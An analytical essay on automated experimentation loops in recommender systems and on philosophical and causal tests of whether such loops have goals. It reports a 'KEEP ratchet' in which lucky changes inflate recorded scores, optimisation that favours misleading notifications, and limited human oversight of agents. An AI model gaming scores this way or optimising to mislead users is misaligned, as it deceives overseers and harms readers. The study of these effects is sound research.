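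It isn't clear that a language model should choose where to search. In a system from Kuaishou, people define a set of directions, such as the architecture or the training objective, and a language model writes a concrete change in whichever direction is selected. *RecHarness* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of selecting the direction, measuring how often the item a user chose next appeared among the recommender's top ten. A bandit that only counted each direction's successes and failures reached 0.637, a language model that read the history reached 0.589, and random choice reached 0.574. The language model wrote the changes in all three cases, so the comparison doesn't test blind edits. It does show that a simple count can inform part of the search, and in this case it did so better than a language model.

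When progress stalls, the same system may try a structural change and adjust the result for several rounds before deciding whether to keep it. This gives it a way to cross gaps like the one between the news app and its four-word question. Without this mechanism, the score stopped at 0.599.

### Who decides what reaches users

Companies differ in how much of the decision they leave to the software. The table compares YouTube's system with *AgentX* and two others. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Kuaishou system, for online shopping, and *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes the system at the Chinese games company NetEase.

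| System | What goes into a live test | What happens after a good result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | The online agent ranks candidates and starts tests | Engineers review the metrics |
| *AgentX* | People approve ideas, then agents write the code and start tests | An agent gives a verdict, and a launch review follows |
| *AutoLR* | Engineers choose from the candidates the software has prepared | A human launch review decides on full rollout |
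| *A/B Agent* | The agent proposes, and people can block a test only for risks to the system | The agent plans the next round from it |

In *AgentX*, an agent decides after each test whether to keep the change, extend the test or discard the change. A change that severely damages a guardrail metric is blocked. If the damage is moderate, people decide whether the gain is large enough to let the change through. Only 100 of the system's 374 ideas reached live traffic. The system's ideas led to a launchable change 2.7% of the time, compared with 5.1% for an engineer's. But each of the system's three parallel copies produced 1.1 launchable changes a week, while an engineer produced 0.08. The total gain in time spent on the app was 3.7 times an engineer's, so the average launch gained only about a quarter as much as an engineer's.

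Of these systems, the A/B Agent leaves the least judgment to people. Human experts check its proposals for technical risk, but they don't modify them or judge whether they are beneficial. The software scores each version by its gains on the core metrics, minus a penalty for any fall in a guardrail metric, and uses the scores to design the next version. In five rounds over eight days, each on 10% of traffic, it raised the value of goods sold by 4.8%. Experts took ten rounds and 14 days to raise it by 2.7%. The agent was clearly faster, but the difference in sales could be due to chance, because the confidence intervals overlap considerably (2.4% to 7.3% for the agent, −0.2% to 5.6% for the experts). The experts' version also raised the number of orders by more, 2.3% against 1.1%. Perhaps the agent's version shifted sales toward more expensive goods, and Jiang and colleagues' process doesn't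 require anyone to consider whether such a shift is good for customers.

At NetEase, people control everything users see, but the offline part of the loop runs by itself and has a weakness that Zhang and colleagues call the "KEEP ratchet". If a change improves the offline score by more than a set amount in a single run, the software adopts it as the baseline for later experiments. Some useless changes pass this test by luck and stay in the code, and the recorded score can only go up, whether or not the model being optimized gets better. The software could have raised the threshold based on how much repeated runs differ, but this calibration was switched off in the configuration the team audited. About 70 of 1,586 completed evaluations became new baselines, and the records don't show how many of those were false improvements. A language model that sees past results could make this worse by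 proposing more changes like the lucky ones.

All these accounts of deployed systems, including the descriptions of how independently the agents work, come from the companies that built the systems. *AgentX* reports the lower success rate per idea and *AutoLR* reports the ratchet, and publishing these unflattering results counts in the companies' favour.

### Whether the components are still non-agentic

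These loops make it harder to say that their parts are not agents. YouTube's personas form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their plans, so it would be strange to group them with a template generator.

Whether a component is non-agentic depends on which outcome it would have to represent or plan for. Suppose the news app replaces its template generator with a language model and tells it to get more opens. The model might reason that shorter texts fit better on a phone screen. It is then planning how to raise opens without considering what readers learn from the notifications. It might instead reason that readers will tap if the text hides the name, in which case it represents the withholding of information, but only in one text. To represent what the loop does over a year, it would have to consider that people who get such texts every day start tapping out of habit, and that readers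 who wanted the facts leave. If it chose its texts to cause this drift, the drift would be planned. In the first two cases, the model is an agent with respect to opens, and the drift can happen without being planned.

At YouTube, the metrics are in the prompts, so the agents clearly plan to raise them. The published prompts don't mention what happens to viewers' habits or tastes in the process. A language model could infer some of these effects, especially one that studies user logs. One could look for such reasoning in the short explanations that come with the offline agent's proposals. These explanations are imperfect evidence, since a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice, and causal tests of agency would be more direct.

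In one case from *AgentX*, a component represented some wider effects of a change while the loop continued to pursue its metric, watch time. An agent proposed boosting videos that people share, save or replay, but the first test raised watch time by only 0.021%. The agent analysing the test noted small falls in several measures of viewing variety. It also suggested that the boost might be favouring bait, since low-quality viral videos get shared too. The second version ignored shares and replays below a threshold, varied the boost with how active the user was, and started from a score based on viewing duration. Watch time rose by 0.071%. The finding about variety contributed to the redesign, but none of the three modifications dealt with variety directly.

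One could argue that these loops are now ordinary agents. By "AI agent", most people mean a language model with a stated aim, tools for acting on the world and the ability to learn from failure, and the journal adds the long memory that a single call to the model lacks. On this view, YouTube's loop is an agent that pursues the company's metrics, so anyone assessing its risks can use what is already known about agents with badly chosen goals and doesn't need a theory of optimization without agents.

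That seems right as far as the metrics go. An assessor who described YouTube's loop as a set of harmless mechanical parts would be wrong, though she could accurately describe the notification loop that way. But the agents' plans don't fully explain where such a loop ends up. In *AgentX*, nine out of ten ideas that reached live traffic failed to qualify for launch, so the users' reactions decided much of what stayed in the app. This failure rate doesn't show that the writer is not an agent, since most engineers' ideas fail too. But somebody who knew all of the writer's plans and nothing about the users would predict the app's development rather badly.

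These loops can also favor misleading text when the language model writing it tries to be truthful. In El and Zou's experiment, the prompts included instructions to stay truthful, but training on the audience's choices still made misleading content more common in most comparisons. If the news app's language model were instructed never to mislead readers, it might try to comply and still produce some texts that withhold a little more than others. The test platform would keep selecting those texts whenever they got more opens.

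## Philosophical accounts of having a goal, applied to a selection loop

Someone who saw only the news app's notifications might say that the app aims to keep its readers uninformed. Whether that could be literally true depends on what it takes to have a goal. Philosophers and engineers have given several accounts in which having a goal doesn't require a human mind, and five of them are relevant to selection loops.

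Applying each account to the same five cases helps to compare them. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C. A river reaches the sea. A termite colony builds a mound that no termite could build alone. Natural selection produces animals that suit their surroundings. The fifth case is the notification loop in its plain form, with a template generator instead of a language model. This loop has two outcomes to consider: more opens, which is written into the test platform's rule, and less information in the texts, which is not written into any component.

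### Control by error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wanted to make purpose respectable in science again. They classified behaviour by how an object's output relates to its input and ignored what is inside the object. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with some other object or event. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it, which means that the remaining distance from the goal determines what the object does next. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, because its hands are not moving toward any final condition.

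A thermostat with its heater is a clear case of control by error. A river is passive, since gravity supplies the energy and no signal from the sea steers the water. Termites supply their own energy, and negative feedback may well guide them when they repair a hole. But the error they respond to is probably something local, like a draught, rather than how far the mound is from being finished. Natural selection has no final condition. It favours whichever variants leave more descendants than their rivals, however many or few that is.

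The notification loop resembles natural selection in this respect, even though people call such systems feedback loops. The platform compares two texts, keeps the better one and starts the next test from it, without ever measuring how far opens fall short of a target. This is closer to positive feedback, which adds to a signal without correcting it. The limit on unsubscriptions looks more like a target, but it only blocks texts that exceed it and does nothing to bring unsubscriptions back down. If the owner had asked for exactly 50,000 opens a day, and the platform made the texts duller whenever opens rose above that, the loop would fit the definition.

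One component, the retraining job, does fit this account, because the ranker's prediction error determines how the job changes the weights. The clearest goal in the app is therefore accurate prediction, and on this account neither more opens nor less information is a goal.

Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some point. This is a serious problem for their account, because some goals don't exist. Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that a salmon may swim toward the stream where it hatched after the stream has dried up and can no longer send signals. The 1943 essay contains material for a reply, because it also describes the error as the difference between the object's present state and the final state that an observer interprets as its purpose. For example, when a broken boiler leaves a house below its thermostat's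 setting of 20°C, the difference between the two temperatures is still an error.

The reply works for the thermostat because the dial stores the setting. In the salmon, some inner state would have to store the goal, so the reply relies on the inside of the object after all. Without such a state, it is hard to say what counts as an error. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, suggested that one could describe negative feedback without mentioning a goal, as effects of an object's behaviour that act back on the object and oppose what it is doing. Reader boredom fits that description, since overused teasers get fewer opens and start to lose tests, but this is no reason to say that the loop aims at boredom.

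### Reaching the same end by different routes

The philosopher Ernest Nagel also identified goals by how systems behave, but he didn't treat an error signal as essential. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, states the two main conditions. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves the outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, that would otherwise prevent the outcome. Nagel's standard example is human blood, which stays at about 90% water. When that percentage changes, the kidneys adjust how fast they remove water and the muscles adjust how fast they release it.

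These conditions are close to Flint's definition of an optimizing system, and both include very simple cases, such as a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Nagel did not want to count such cases as goal-directed, because the term would then apply to nearly every process and be uninformative. He therefore required the variables that govern the system to be independent of one another.

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau examines several versions of this requirement. In the version Nagel reached after criticism, disturbances and corrections must be independent except where the system itself links them. Nagel illustrates this with the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. No law of nature links the two, so the link comes from the way the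 engineer assembled the machine.

The notification loop meets all three conditions. It is plastic and persistent for the same reasons that it fits Flint's definition. It meets the third condition because, if an engineer switches the platform off, any template is compatible with any taste among the readers, just as any spread of the arms is compatible with any speed.

The loop passes the test for having a goal with too many outcomes. Its texts reliably get more opens over time, but they also contain less information and perhaps fewer words, and the loop restores all these outcomes after a disturbance. Israel Scheffler called a similar problem the difficulty of multiple goals. In his example, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges, and its behavior is equally consistent with waiting for a mouse and waiting for a bird.

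The usual answer is to ask what would happen in other circumstances. The cat would chase a mouse if one appeared, and the templates would include the full facts again if readers began to prefer them. This suggests that the loop is directed at opens, and that leaving facts out is only its means of getting opens from its present readers. Tugby thinks such answers are broadly right but hard to turn into a definition, because the obvious formulations either have counterexamples or become empty.

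Bedau's deeper objection is that Nagel's extra condition doesn't exclude the marble. If someone shatters the bowl, the marble no longer returns to the bottom, so its return also depends on how the system is put together. The river likewise reaches the sea only because of the shape of the land. Making a system more complicated doesn't give it a goal either. Bedau imagines a pendulum that hangs from a balloon on a rubber band, above an electromagnet, with the length of the band depending on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The pendulum still has no goal, even though its restoring forces are very complex and indirect.

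In Bedau's view, the pendulum lacks a goal because its behavior has no value for anything. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl benefits nobody, but the same marble and bowl inside an animal's organ of balance would belong to a system with a goal. The beneficiary must have interests of its own, as a person or a plant does. By this standard, the notification loop is part of a goal-directed system only because its owner gains from the opens. The standard excludes the pendulum, but it has the drawback that the loop could lose its goal if opens stopped earning money, even if it wrote, tested and restored its texts exactly as before.

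### Goals that help to predict

In Daniel Dennett's account, taking the intentional stance means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals, and expecting it to do what would serve those goals. Dennett holds that if these predictions are right often enough to be useful, the system has goals in the only sense that matters. As Okasha explains the view, there is no sharp line between real and "as if" intentions, so it is a mistake to ask whether the behaviour really comes from something like a desire.

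Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, apply this view to combinations of AI systems, and ascribe goals only where doing so is predictive. They write that it may be unreasonable to model one termite as having the goal of building a mound, although ascribing that goal to the colony could predict its behaviour very well. Similarly, it might not help to describe individual narrow AI tools as having goals, but their combination may act as if it has one. In their example, a group of moderation bots on a large social network could subtly but systematically shift users' political views, even though each bot is programmed only to increase engagement or to filter out unwanted content.

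Hammond and colleagues treat emergent goals separately from emergent capabilities. Narrow systems for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals might together be able to design dangerous compounds that none of them could design alone. That capability doesn't determine what the combined system will tend to do. Hammond and colleagues say that all this is rather speculative. They cite a swarm of simple robots, modelled on termites, that builds large structures without central coordination. But in 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, or of any collective agency that posed an obvious risk.

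It isn't clear that the moderation bots would meet the standard of prediction. The political goal is worth ascribing only if it helps an observer predict something they couldn't predict from knowing that the bots increase engagement and filter content. If tastes changed and the opposite politics became more engaging, the engagement bots would presumably promote that instead, and an observer who had ascribed the political goal would predict the wrong behaviour. The ascription would be more useful for prediction if the bots kept pushing in the same political direction when engagement no longer favoured it, perhaps because the filters had removed most of the other side's posts.

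A similar check narrows down the goal of the notification loop. An observer who supposes that the loop wants more opens this week will usually predict which of two texts survives, and will also predict that a restored name disappears. If she supposes that it wants as many opens as possible over the years, she will wrongly expect it to stop wearing out its readers. If she supposes that it wants to keep readers ignorant, her predictions will hold only until a factual text gets more opens. The intentional stance therefore supports a fairly modest goal, limited to the current test.

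Treating the thermostat as having a goal predicts its behaviour well, but so does a description of its switch. Treating the river as trying to reach the sea predicts badly, because a traveller bound for the sea would walk over a low ridge, while the water collects behind it in a lake. Natural selection is a harder case. Biologists often predict an animal's evolved behaviour by treating the animal as if it wanted to leave offspring. Okasha argues that this requires unity of purpose, meaning that the animal's traits all contribute to one overall goal, and that natural selection doesn't guarantee this. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome that destroys the sperm bearing a Y. These males end up with far fewer viable sperm, but the chromosome spreads. An observer who expected selection to work for the good of the fly would not understand why it spreads.

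A system can work against a person's interests in this "as if" sense without representing them. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, calls a system adversarial toward a person if it behaves as if it were maximizing a measure that depends on the person acting against her own considered goals. The notification loop is adversarial in this sense toward a reader who has decided to look at her phone less, although it holds no record of her decision.

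The goals may exist only in the observer's head. Psychologists have found that from an early age people see purposes where there are none, and Okasha suspects that this explains why so many different processes strike us as goal-directed. Portia spiders, for example, take long detours to reach their prey and seem to scan the ground first, as if planning a route, but experiments show that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view.

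A defender of Dennett can answer that the experiments count against the planning explanation because it predicted wrongly. On this account, claims about goals have to pass such tests, so goals aren't just a matter of how the behaviour looks to us. That seems a good answer to the charge of wishful thinking. But it doesn't help identify what produces the behaviour, since a rule about lines and a mental map can produce the same detour.

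### What a text is for

Selected-effects accounts define an item's function by its history. In Larry Wright's 1973 analysis, the function of an item is Z if the item is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of its being there. The function of hearts is to pump blood because pumping blood is why animals have them. Justin Garson's later version refers to selection directly, defining a trait's function as the effect that led to its being copied or retained more than other members of a population. Retention without copying is enough, so the account is easy to apply to templates.

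The nameless template is in use because it got more opens than its rival, so getting opens is its function. Whether withholding information is also its function depends on why readers tapped. Okasha notes that when a behaviour has one effect that leads to a second, advantageous effect, both contribute to the advantage, and which one we call "the" function is partly a matter of convention. If people tapped to find out who had responded to the leak, then withholding the name helped to get the opens, and the platform kept the text partly because it withheld the name. If they tapped because the shorter text fitted on the screen, the missing name was a by-product, but the platform's counts would be the same in both cases.

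The switch in a thermostat has a function because engineers kept the design that held the temperature steady. Termites' building habits have a function because those habits helped earlier colonies survive. Natural selection gives functions to other things but has no function itself, because it was not selected over rival processes.

Wright's formula gives functions to things that shouldn't have them. A river bed stays open because water flows through it and carries off the silt, and water flows through it because it is open. So the bed seems to be there for the sake of carrying water to the sea. Garson's requirement of a population excludes the river bed, at least if no other river beds compete for the same water. Capraru, who also wants to avoid ascribing too many functions or too few, adds a condition that the item must contribute to a goal, but this condition requires a definition of a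 goal.

### Selection for a result the winner doesn't aim at

Okasha remarks that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Similarly, a template is a line of text with a slot in it, and it has the function of getting opens but isn't trying to get them.

The same gap can exist in something that acts. Worker honeybees eat the eggs that other workers lay, and biologists sometimes say the workers want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. This is useful shorthand for why the habit evolved, but a bee's nervous system is too simple for such a wish, and the bee is just following hormonal impulses. Selection favoured the habit for its effect on whose offspring survive, and the bee needed no idea of that effect to produce it.

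When something does have a goal, that goal may differ from the result that selection favoured. Wright's example is plankton that move up and down in the water daily. Experiments with artificial light suggest that their goal is to keep the light around them constant. Their ancestors survived for a different reason, and Okasha thinks it was probably that the movement kept them away from predators. In the waters where they evolved, keeping the light constant was a good enough way to stay safe. Selection acted only on the results, so it could not favour plankton that sought safety itself over plankton that merely followed the light.

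So a model need not want opens just because a loop selected it for getting them. Suppose the news app tuned a language model on its winning texts. The model might come to prefer short, teasing sentences without representing opens at all, or it might form some representation of what readers tap on and write for that. Either model would win tests. The two would behave differently if readers changed, but the tests that selected the model took place before the change. Selection can produce things with aims, as it did with animals, but a record of winning isn't enough to show which aim, if any, a selected thing has.

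### Attitudes that belong to the group

According to the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, an agent has states that represent how things are and states that specify how it requires things to be, and it can act to change things when the two don't match. They count a group as an agent only if the group itself has these states.

List and Pettit use a puzzle about voting to argue that a group's opinions are more than a summary of its members' opinions. Suppose the news company has three directors, who vote on whether teasers drive readers away, whether the app should drop teasers if they do, and whether the app should drop its teasers. The first director votes yes on all three questions. The second thinks that teasers drive readers away but that the app should keep them anyway. The third thinks that the app should drop teasers if they drive readers away, but that they don't. The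 majority votes yes on the first two questions and no on the third, which is inconsistent. To act sensibly, the board has to adopt an opinion of its own, which most of its members reject, on at least one question.

The company as a whole meets the conditions fairly clearly, since it has accounts, plans and a board that acts when the accounts fall short of the plans. The notification loop has some of the pieces. The ranker estimates the chance that a user opens a text, the platform's rule favours opens, and the app sends texts accordingly. Such pieces can amount to more together than separately. For example, Hammond and colleagues mention a machine learning method in which a short-sighted "actor" and a passive "critic" together become capable of long-term planning. But the platform's rule specifies only which of two texts to keep, not how things should be. At most, the loop has a very thin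 motive concerning opens. It has no motive concerning what readers know, because no state in it represents that.

A thermostat has a reading, a setting and a way to act when they differ, so it comes close to meeting the conditions for being an agent, though it isn't a group. A termite colony probably has no state that specifies a finished mound. Rivers and natural selection have no state that specifies an outcome.

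### The text, the process and the company

When someone says the app "wants" clicks, the goal could belong to the selected text, to the process that selects it, or to the company that set the metric. These are easy to confuse because all three are related to clicks.

The text has a function but no aim. The company has an aim and uses opens only as a proxy for it. The process would keep tending toward opens even if the board changed its mind, as long as nobody changed the code.

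Tugby reports two reasons why theorists in Nagel's tradition deny that the process inherits its goal from the people who built it. A designer's intention isn't necessary, because a system that came about by accident could have the right organization. It isn't sufficient either, because a system can be organized for something its designer never meant. Rosenblueth and Wiener gave the example of a weapon that turns out to be directed at innocent victims. An intention is also already a goal, so an account that relied on it would explain one goal by another.

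The distinction matters most when information is withheld. If anything has withholding information as a goal, it is the process. The text doesn't have that goal, and neither does the company, unless the board notices the drift and keeps the loop running because of it.

### An inner representation of the outcome

The table gives the result for each case. In the row for selected effects, "yes" means the parts have the outcome as their function, which is weaker than having it as a goal.

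| Account | Thermostat | River | Termite colony | Natural selection | Loop: more opens | Loop: less information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback control | Yes | No | For repairs, perhaps | No | No, as it has no target level | No |
| Persistence and plasticity | Yes | Hard to exclude | Yes | Only for a trait in stable surroundings | Yes | Yes, judging by actual behaviour |
| Intentional stance | Yes | No | Yes | Not reliably | Yes, within the current test | Only while teasers win |
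| Selected effects | Yes | No, if a population is required | Yes | No | Yes, for the text | Depends on why readers tap |
| Group agency | Nearly, but not a group | No | Probably not | No | Barely | No |

The accounts disagree mostly about whether a system must contain a representation of the outcome. Nagel, Dennett and the selected-effects theorists don't require one, and their accounts allow withheld information to be a goal or a function. List and Pettit do require one, and their account rules this out. As stated, the feedback-control account needs only an error signal, but it seems to need a stored goal as well to explain the salmon.

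Okasha gives an argument for requiring a representation of the goal. People act erratically on their intentions, give up, or switch to something else, so their behaviour is often neither persistent nor plastic. We still count it as goal-directed because it comes from a representation of a goal. Okasha concludes that if goal-directed processes have something real in common, it must be in the mechanism, and that the best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. The state doesn't have to be conscious, and the thermostat's dial could be enough.

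This requirement may exclude too much. A tadpole reliably grows into a frog, but it is controversial whether its genes represent the frog. Okasha leaves the matter open and allows that the processes called goal-directed may not all be of a single kind. In that case, there is no general answer to whether the loop has a goal, though each of the narrower questions in the table still has an answer.

An investigator can at least use the requirement to decide where to look. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish a system that only appears to have a goal from one with a mechanism that stores information about a goal. In the plain notification loop, an engineer could settle much of the question by reading the test platform's rule, which refers to opens and unsubscriptions but not to what the reader learns. If a language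 model writes the texts, she would also need intervention-based tests.

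## Causal and predictive tests of goal-directedness

An intervention-based test changes a system's circumstances to see whether it adapts its behaviour. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water well, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

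### Causal graphs and a mouse on ice

The definition relies on causal graphs, in which each variable is a dot. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first by hand, while holding all the others fixed, changes the second. In the news app, an arrow runs from wording to opens, because sending a random half of users a different text changes how many of them open it. Opens and train ticket sales may both rise on weekday mornings, but there is no arrow between them, because selling more tickets wouldn't make anyone open a notification.

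Kenton and colleagues illustrate their test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse decides to go left or right, but one time in four it slips on ice and goes the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time if it chooses right and 30% if it chooses left. In the causal diagram, arrows run from the mouse's decision to its position, and from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

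They then add a second dot for each variable to stand for its mechanism, the rule by which it depends on its causes. The mechanisms here are the mouse's policy, the chance of slipping and the chance that the cheese is on the right. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse starts going left once it has had enough trials to notice. So there is an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy, and the test checks for arrows of this kind. No such arrow leads to the chance of slipping, because the ice is just as slippery wherever the cheese is.

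Further experiments distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. The mouse also adapts to the ice. If it slipped three times in four, for example, it would do better to aim left to end up on the right. But it would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so position is a means. The mouse's response to the cheese doesn't depend on any further effect of the cheese, so getting the cheese is the goal. As a check, this response should disappear if the mouse's decisions stop having any effect. If it doesn't, the policy is changing for some other reason.

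### Reversing the effect of a missing name

To run the test on the notification loop, an engineer has to reverse which texts raise opens. She can't reverse the tastes of 400,000 readers, but she can get the same result by making the delivery software insert the name whenever the template omits it and remove the name whenever the template includes it. She runs two copies of the loop on separate groups of users, one with this swap and one without. Both start from the template "[Name] responds to [event]".

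In the ordinary copy of the loop, templates without a name get 2% more opens, and the name will probably be gone within a month. In the copy with the swap, a template that drops the name sends readers a text that includes it, which reduces opens by 2%. Such a template will almost certainly fail the platform's test, so the slot for the name stays. The two copies follow the same rules but end up with different templates because the template affects opens differently in each. By this test the loop is an agent, with the template as its decision and opens as its goal.

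Kenton and colleagues show how a bandit algorithm also qualifies as an agent. The rule that generates rewards affects the reward in round one, and that reward affects the policy in round two. If we leave out the individual rounds, the graph has a direct arrow from the reward rule to the policy. The notification loop carries results forward in a similar way, through the current template and the ranker's weights.

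The notification loop doesn't meet all the assumptions that guarantee the method draws the right graph. Two of these are that every agent always follows the best policy available and that it breaks ties consistently. The loop can reach only the templates its edits allow, and it may switch among equally good ones. Under weaker assumptions, the method still finds the decisions in a system, but it may also label other variables as decisions.

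### An hour or several months

After one hour, the engineer's two copies still have the same template and ranker weights, and neither test has given a conclusive result. An investigator who stopped watching then would see no adaptation and conclude that there was no agent. The rankers begin to differ after the first night, and the templates begin to differ over the following weeks.

Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about a thermostat. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat would still turn the cooler on whenever the room got cold, so it fails the test. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Likewise, a trained model with frozen weights usually fails, while the process that trained it passes. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often owe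 much of their goal-directedness to the process that creates them. In the notification loop, that process is automatic and never stops, so an investigator can observe the redesign directly.

If a language model writes the variants, the engineer can run part of the test in minutes by editing the record of past results that the model reads, so that texts with names seem to have won, and then asking for new proposals. If the model switches to texts with names, it adapts by itself, without retraining or weekly tests. If it keeps leaving out names although the edited record favors them, the pursuit of opens doesn't explain what it writes.

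### Withheld information as a means

The experiments on means and goals also apply to what readers fail to learn. Suppose people tap on a nameless text to find out who it is about. The wording then affects what they know, which affects opens, just as the mouse's decision affects its position, which affects the cheese. If phones began to show the missing name beside every notification, leaving it out of the text would no longer raise opens, and the loop would stop favouring nameless templates. So the loop responds to how its texts affect what readers know. It would stop responding to this if opens no longer depended on what readers knew, so withholding information is a means, not a goal. If people instead tap because the text is short, showing the name would change nothing in the loop.

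Kenton and colleagues use their method to question an earlier proposal for making recommenders safe. Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than for actual clicks, so that changing the user's opinions would not increase its reward. This works only if the model's predictions don't depend on how people react to what they are shown. If engineers train the model on past clicks, as they commonly do, a change in how people react changes the predictions and therefore the recommender's policy. The recommender is then adapting to how people can be influenced. The news app's nightly refit creates the same sort of dependence.

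### Putting a number on it

The causal test gives only a yes-or-no result. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which puts the intentional stance in mathematical form. Under MEG, a system is goal-directed toward an outcome to the extent that assuming it pursues that outcome helps predict its behavior.

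The investigator first chooses a decision and a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A system can pursue a goal well or badly, so for every level of success she takes the most random policy that achieves it. Such a policy assumes nothing about the system beyond the goal and its competence. For a single choice, these policies have the form

probability of option d ∝ exp(β × expected utility of d),

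where β = 0 is a random choice and a very large β means almost always picking the best option. She then finds the β whose policy, π_β, best predicts what the system actually does, and compares it with a random guess among the n options:

MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(D)] − ln(1/n).

D is the option the system picks, and E is the average over its actual behaviour. If there are several decisions, their terms are added together.

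In the paper's example, a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that side a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability of the mouse's choice is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Giving each side a probability of 0.5 yields −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

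The same calculation applies to the test platform, with the text that truly gets more opens in place of the cheese. If the platform picks that text 90% of the time, the average logarithm is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or −0.325, and the score for opens is 0.37. If it picks the text that is better for readers half the time, no value of β predicts its picks better than a coin toss, and the score for reader benefit is zero.

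MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. At 0.37 nats per choice, eight weekly tests would typically give odds of about 19 to 1 that the system pursues opens rather than picking at random, if the two were equally likely beforehand.

They also tested the measure on a simulated walker that crosses a 4-by-10 grid to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. The score fell toward zero as they made the walker's moves more random. It also fell, from 37.8 to 18.9, when they made the goal region four times as long, because more policies succeed at an easier task and success is then weaker evidence that the walker is directed at the goal. Similarly, high opens in the news app during an election week would be weak evidence that the loop is directed at opens if readers were opening everything anyway. When the researchers instead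 searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36 as the goal region grew, because the walker always went to the nearest part of the region and so looked strongly directed at that part.

### What a high score can hide

A system that reliably avoids an outcome gets the same MEG as one that reliably achieves it. If an engineer reversed the platform's comparison, so that it adopted the less-opened text 90% of the time, its MEG for opens would still be 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign to the MEG of policies that do worse than chance.

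The score of zero for reader benefit can also depend on what the investigator's graph allows the platform to see. Suppose opens and benefit have the weak correlation of −0.2 from the ten-round example, so that the more-opened of two texts is better for readers in 44% of pairs. If the platform sees only which text gets more opens, the score for benefit rises from zero to 0.37. A saboteur who wanted to harm readers and knew only which text gets more opens would also pick the more-opened text, so the platform's behaviour fits the goals of getting opens and harming readers equally well.

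If the graph also gives the platform information about which text is better for readers, a saboteur would use it to pick the worse text directly. The platform picks the worse text only 55% of the time, so the score drops to 0.005. The graph without this information describes the platform more accurately, but only the score from the graph with it distinguishes the pursuit of opens from hostility to readers. At 0.005 nats per test, it would take around 570 tests to reach odds of 20 to 1 against random picking. A company that runs thousands of experiments a year could do that in weeks if it measured reader benefit, while the news app would need eleven years.

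MEG is also worse than the causal test at separating goals from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a target only through an intermediate variable, the decision's MEG is at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. If missing names raise opens only by making readers curious about what they don't know, the loop scores at least as high for what readers don't know as for opens.

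MEG also describes behaviour only in the circumstances the investigator observed, so a high score for withholding information wouldn't show that the withholding depends on readers' present tastes. The paper suggests that combining MEG with interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but leaves this to future work.

### When a group counts as one agent

The causal test found an agent in the notification loop partly because the engineer treated the loop as a single system. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) sets out when such a simplification is justified.

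The method compares two causal graphs of the same system, a detailed one with a dot for each member's decision and a coarse one with a single dot for the group's decision. One translation maps each detailed outcome to a coarse outcome, and another maps each change in the detailed mechanisms to a change in the coarse ones. The coarse graph is valid if changing the detailed system and translating the result always gives the same probabilities as translating the change and applying it to the coarse graph. A strong version also requires that every possible change to the coarse graph correspond to some change in the detailed one.

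The group is an agent if, for some utility function, its node in a valid coarse graph responds rationally in every circumstance. The definition of rational can vary, but the default is best response, which means choosing the option with the highest expected utility given how everything else behaves.

Their main example is actor-critic learning, in which a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring and an actor takes the action with the highest estimate. The critic is optimized for accuracy and the actor for a high rating from the critic, so neither optimizes the reward itself. Suppose action A brings a reward 30% of the time and action B 60%. An accurate critic rates them 0.3 and 0.6, and the actor takes B. If A's rate rises to 80%, the critic raises its estimate and the actor switches to A. In every such case, the pair does what a single agent seeking reward would do. Kenton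 and colleagues had already drawn the pair as one agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove for a one-step version that this is a valid simplification. The ranker and the rule are organized in a similar way, since the ranker predicts opens and the rule puts the top-scoring choice into a test.

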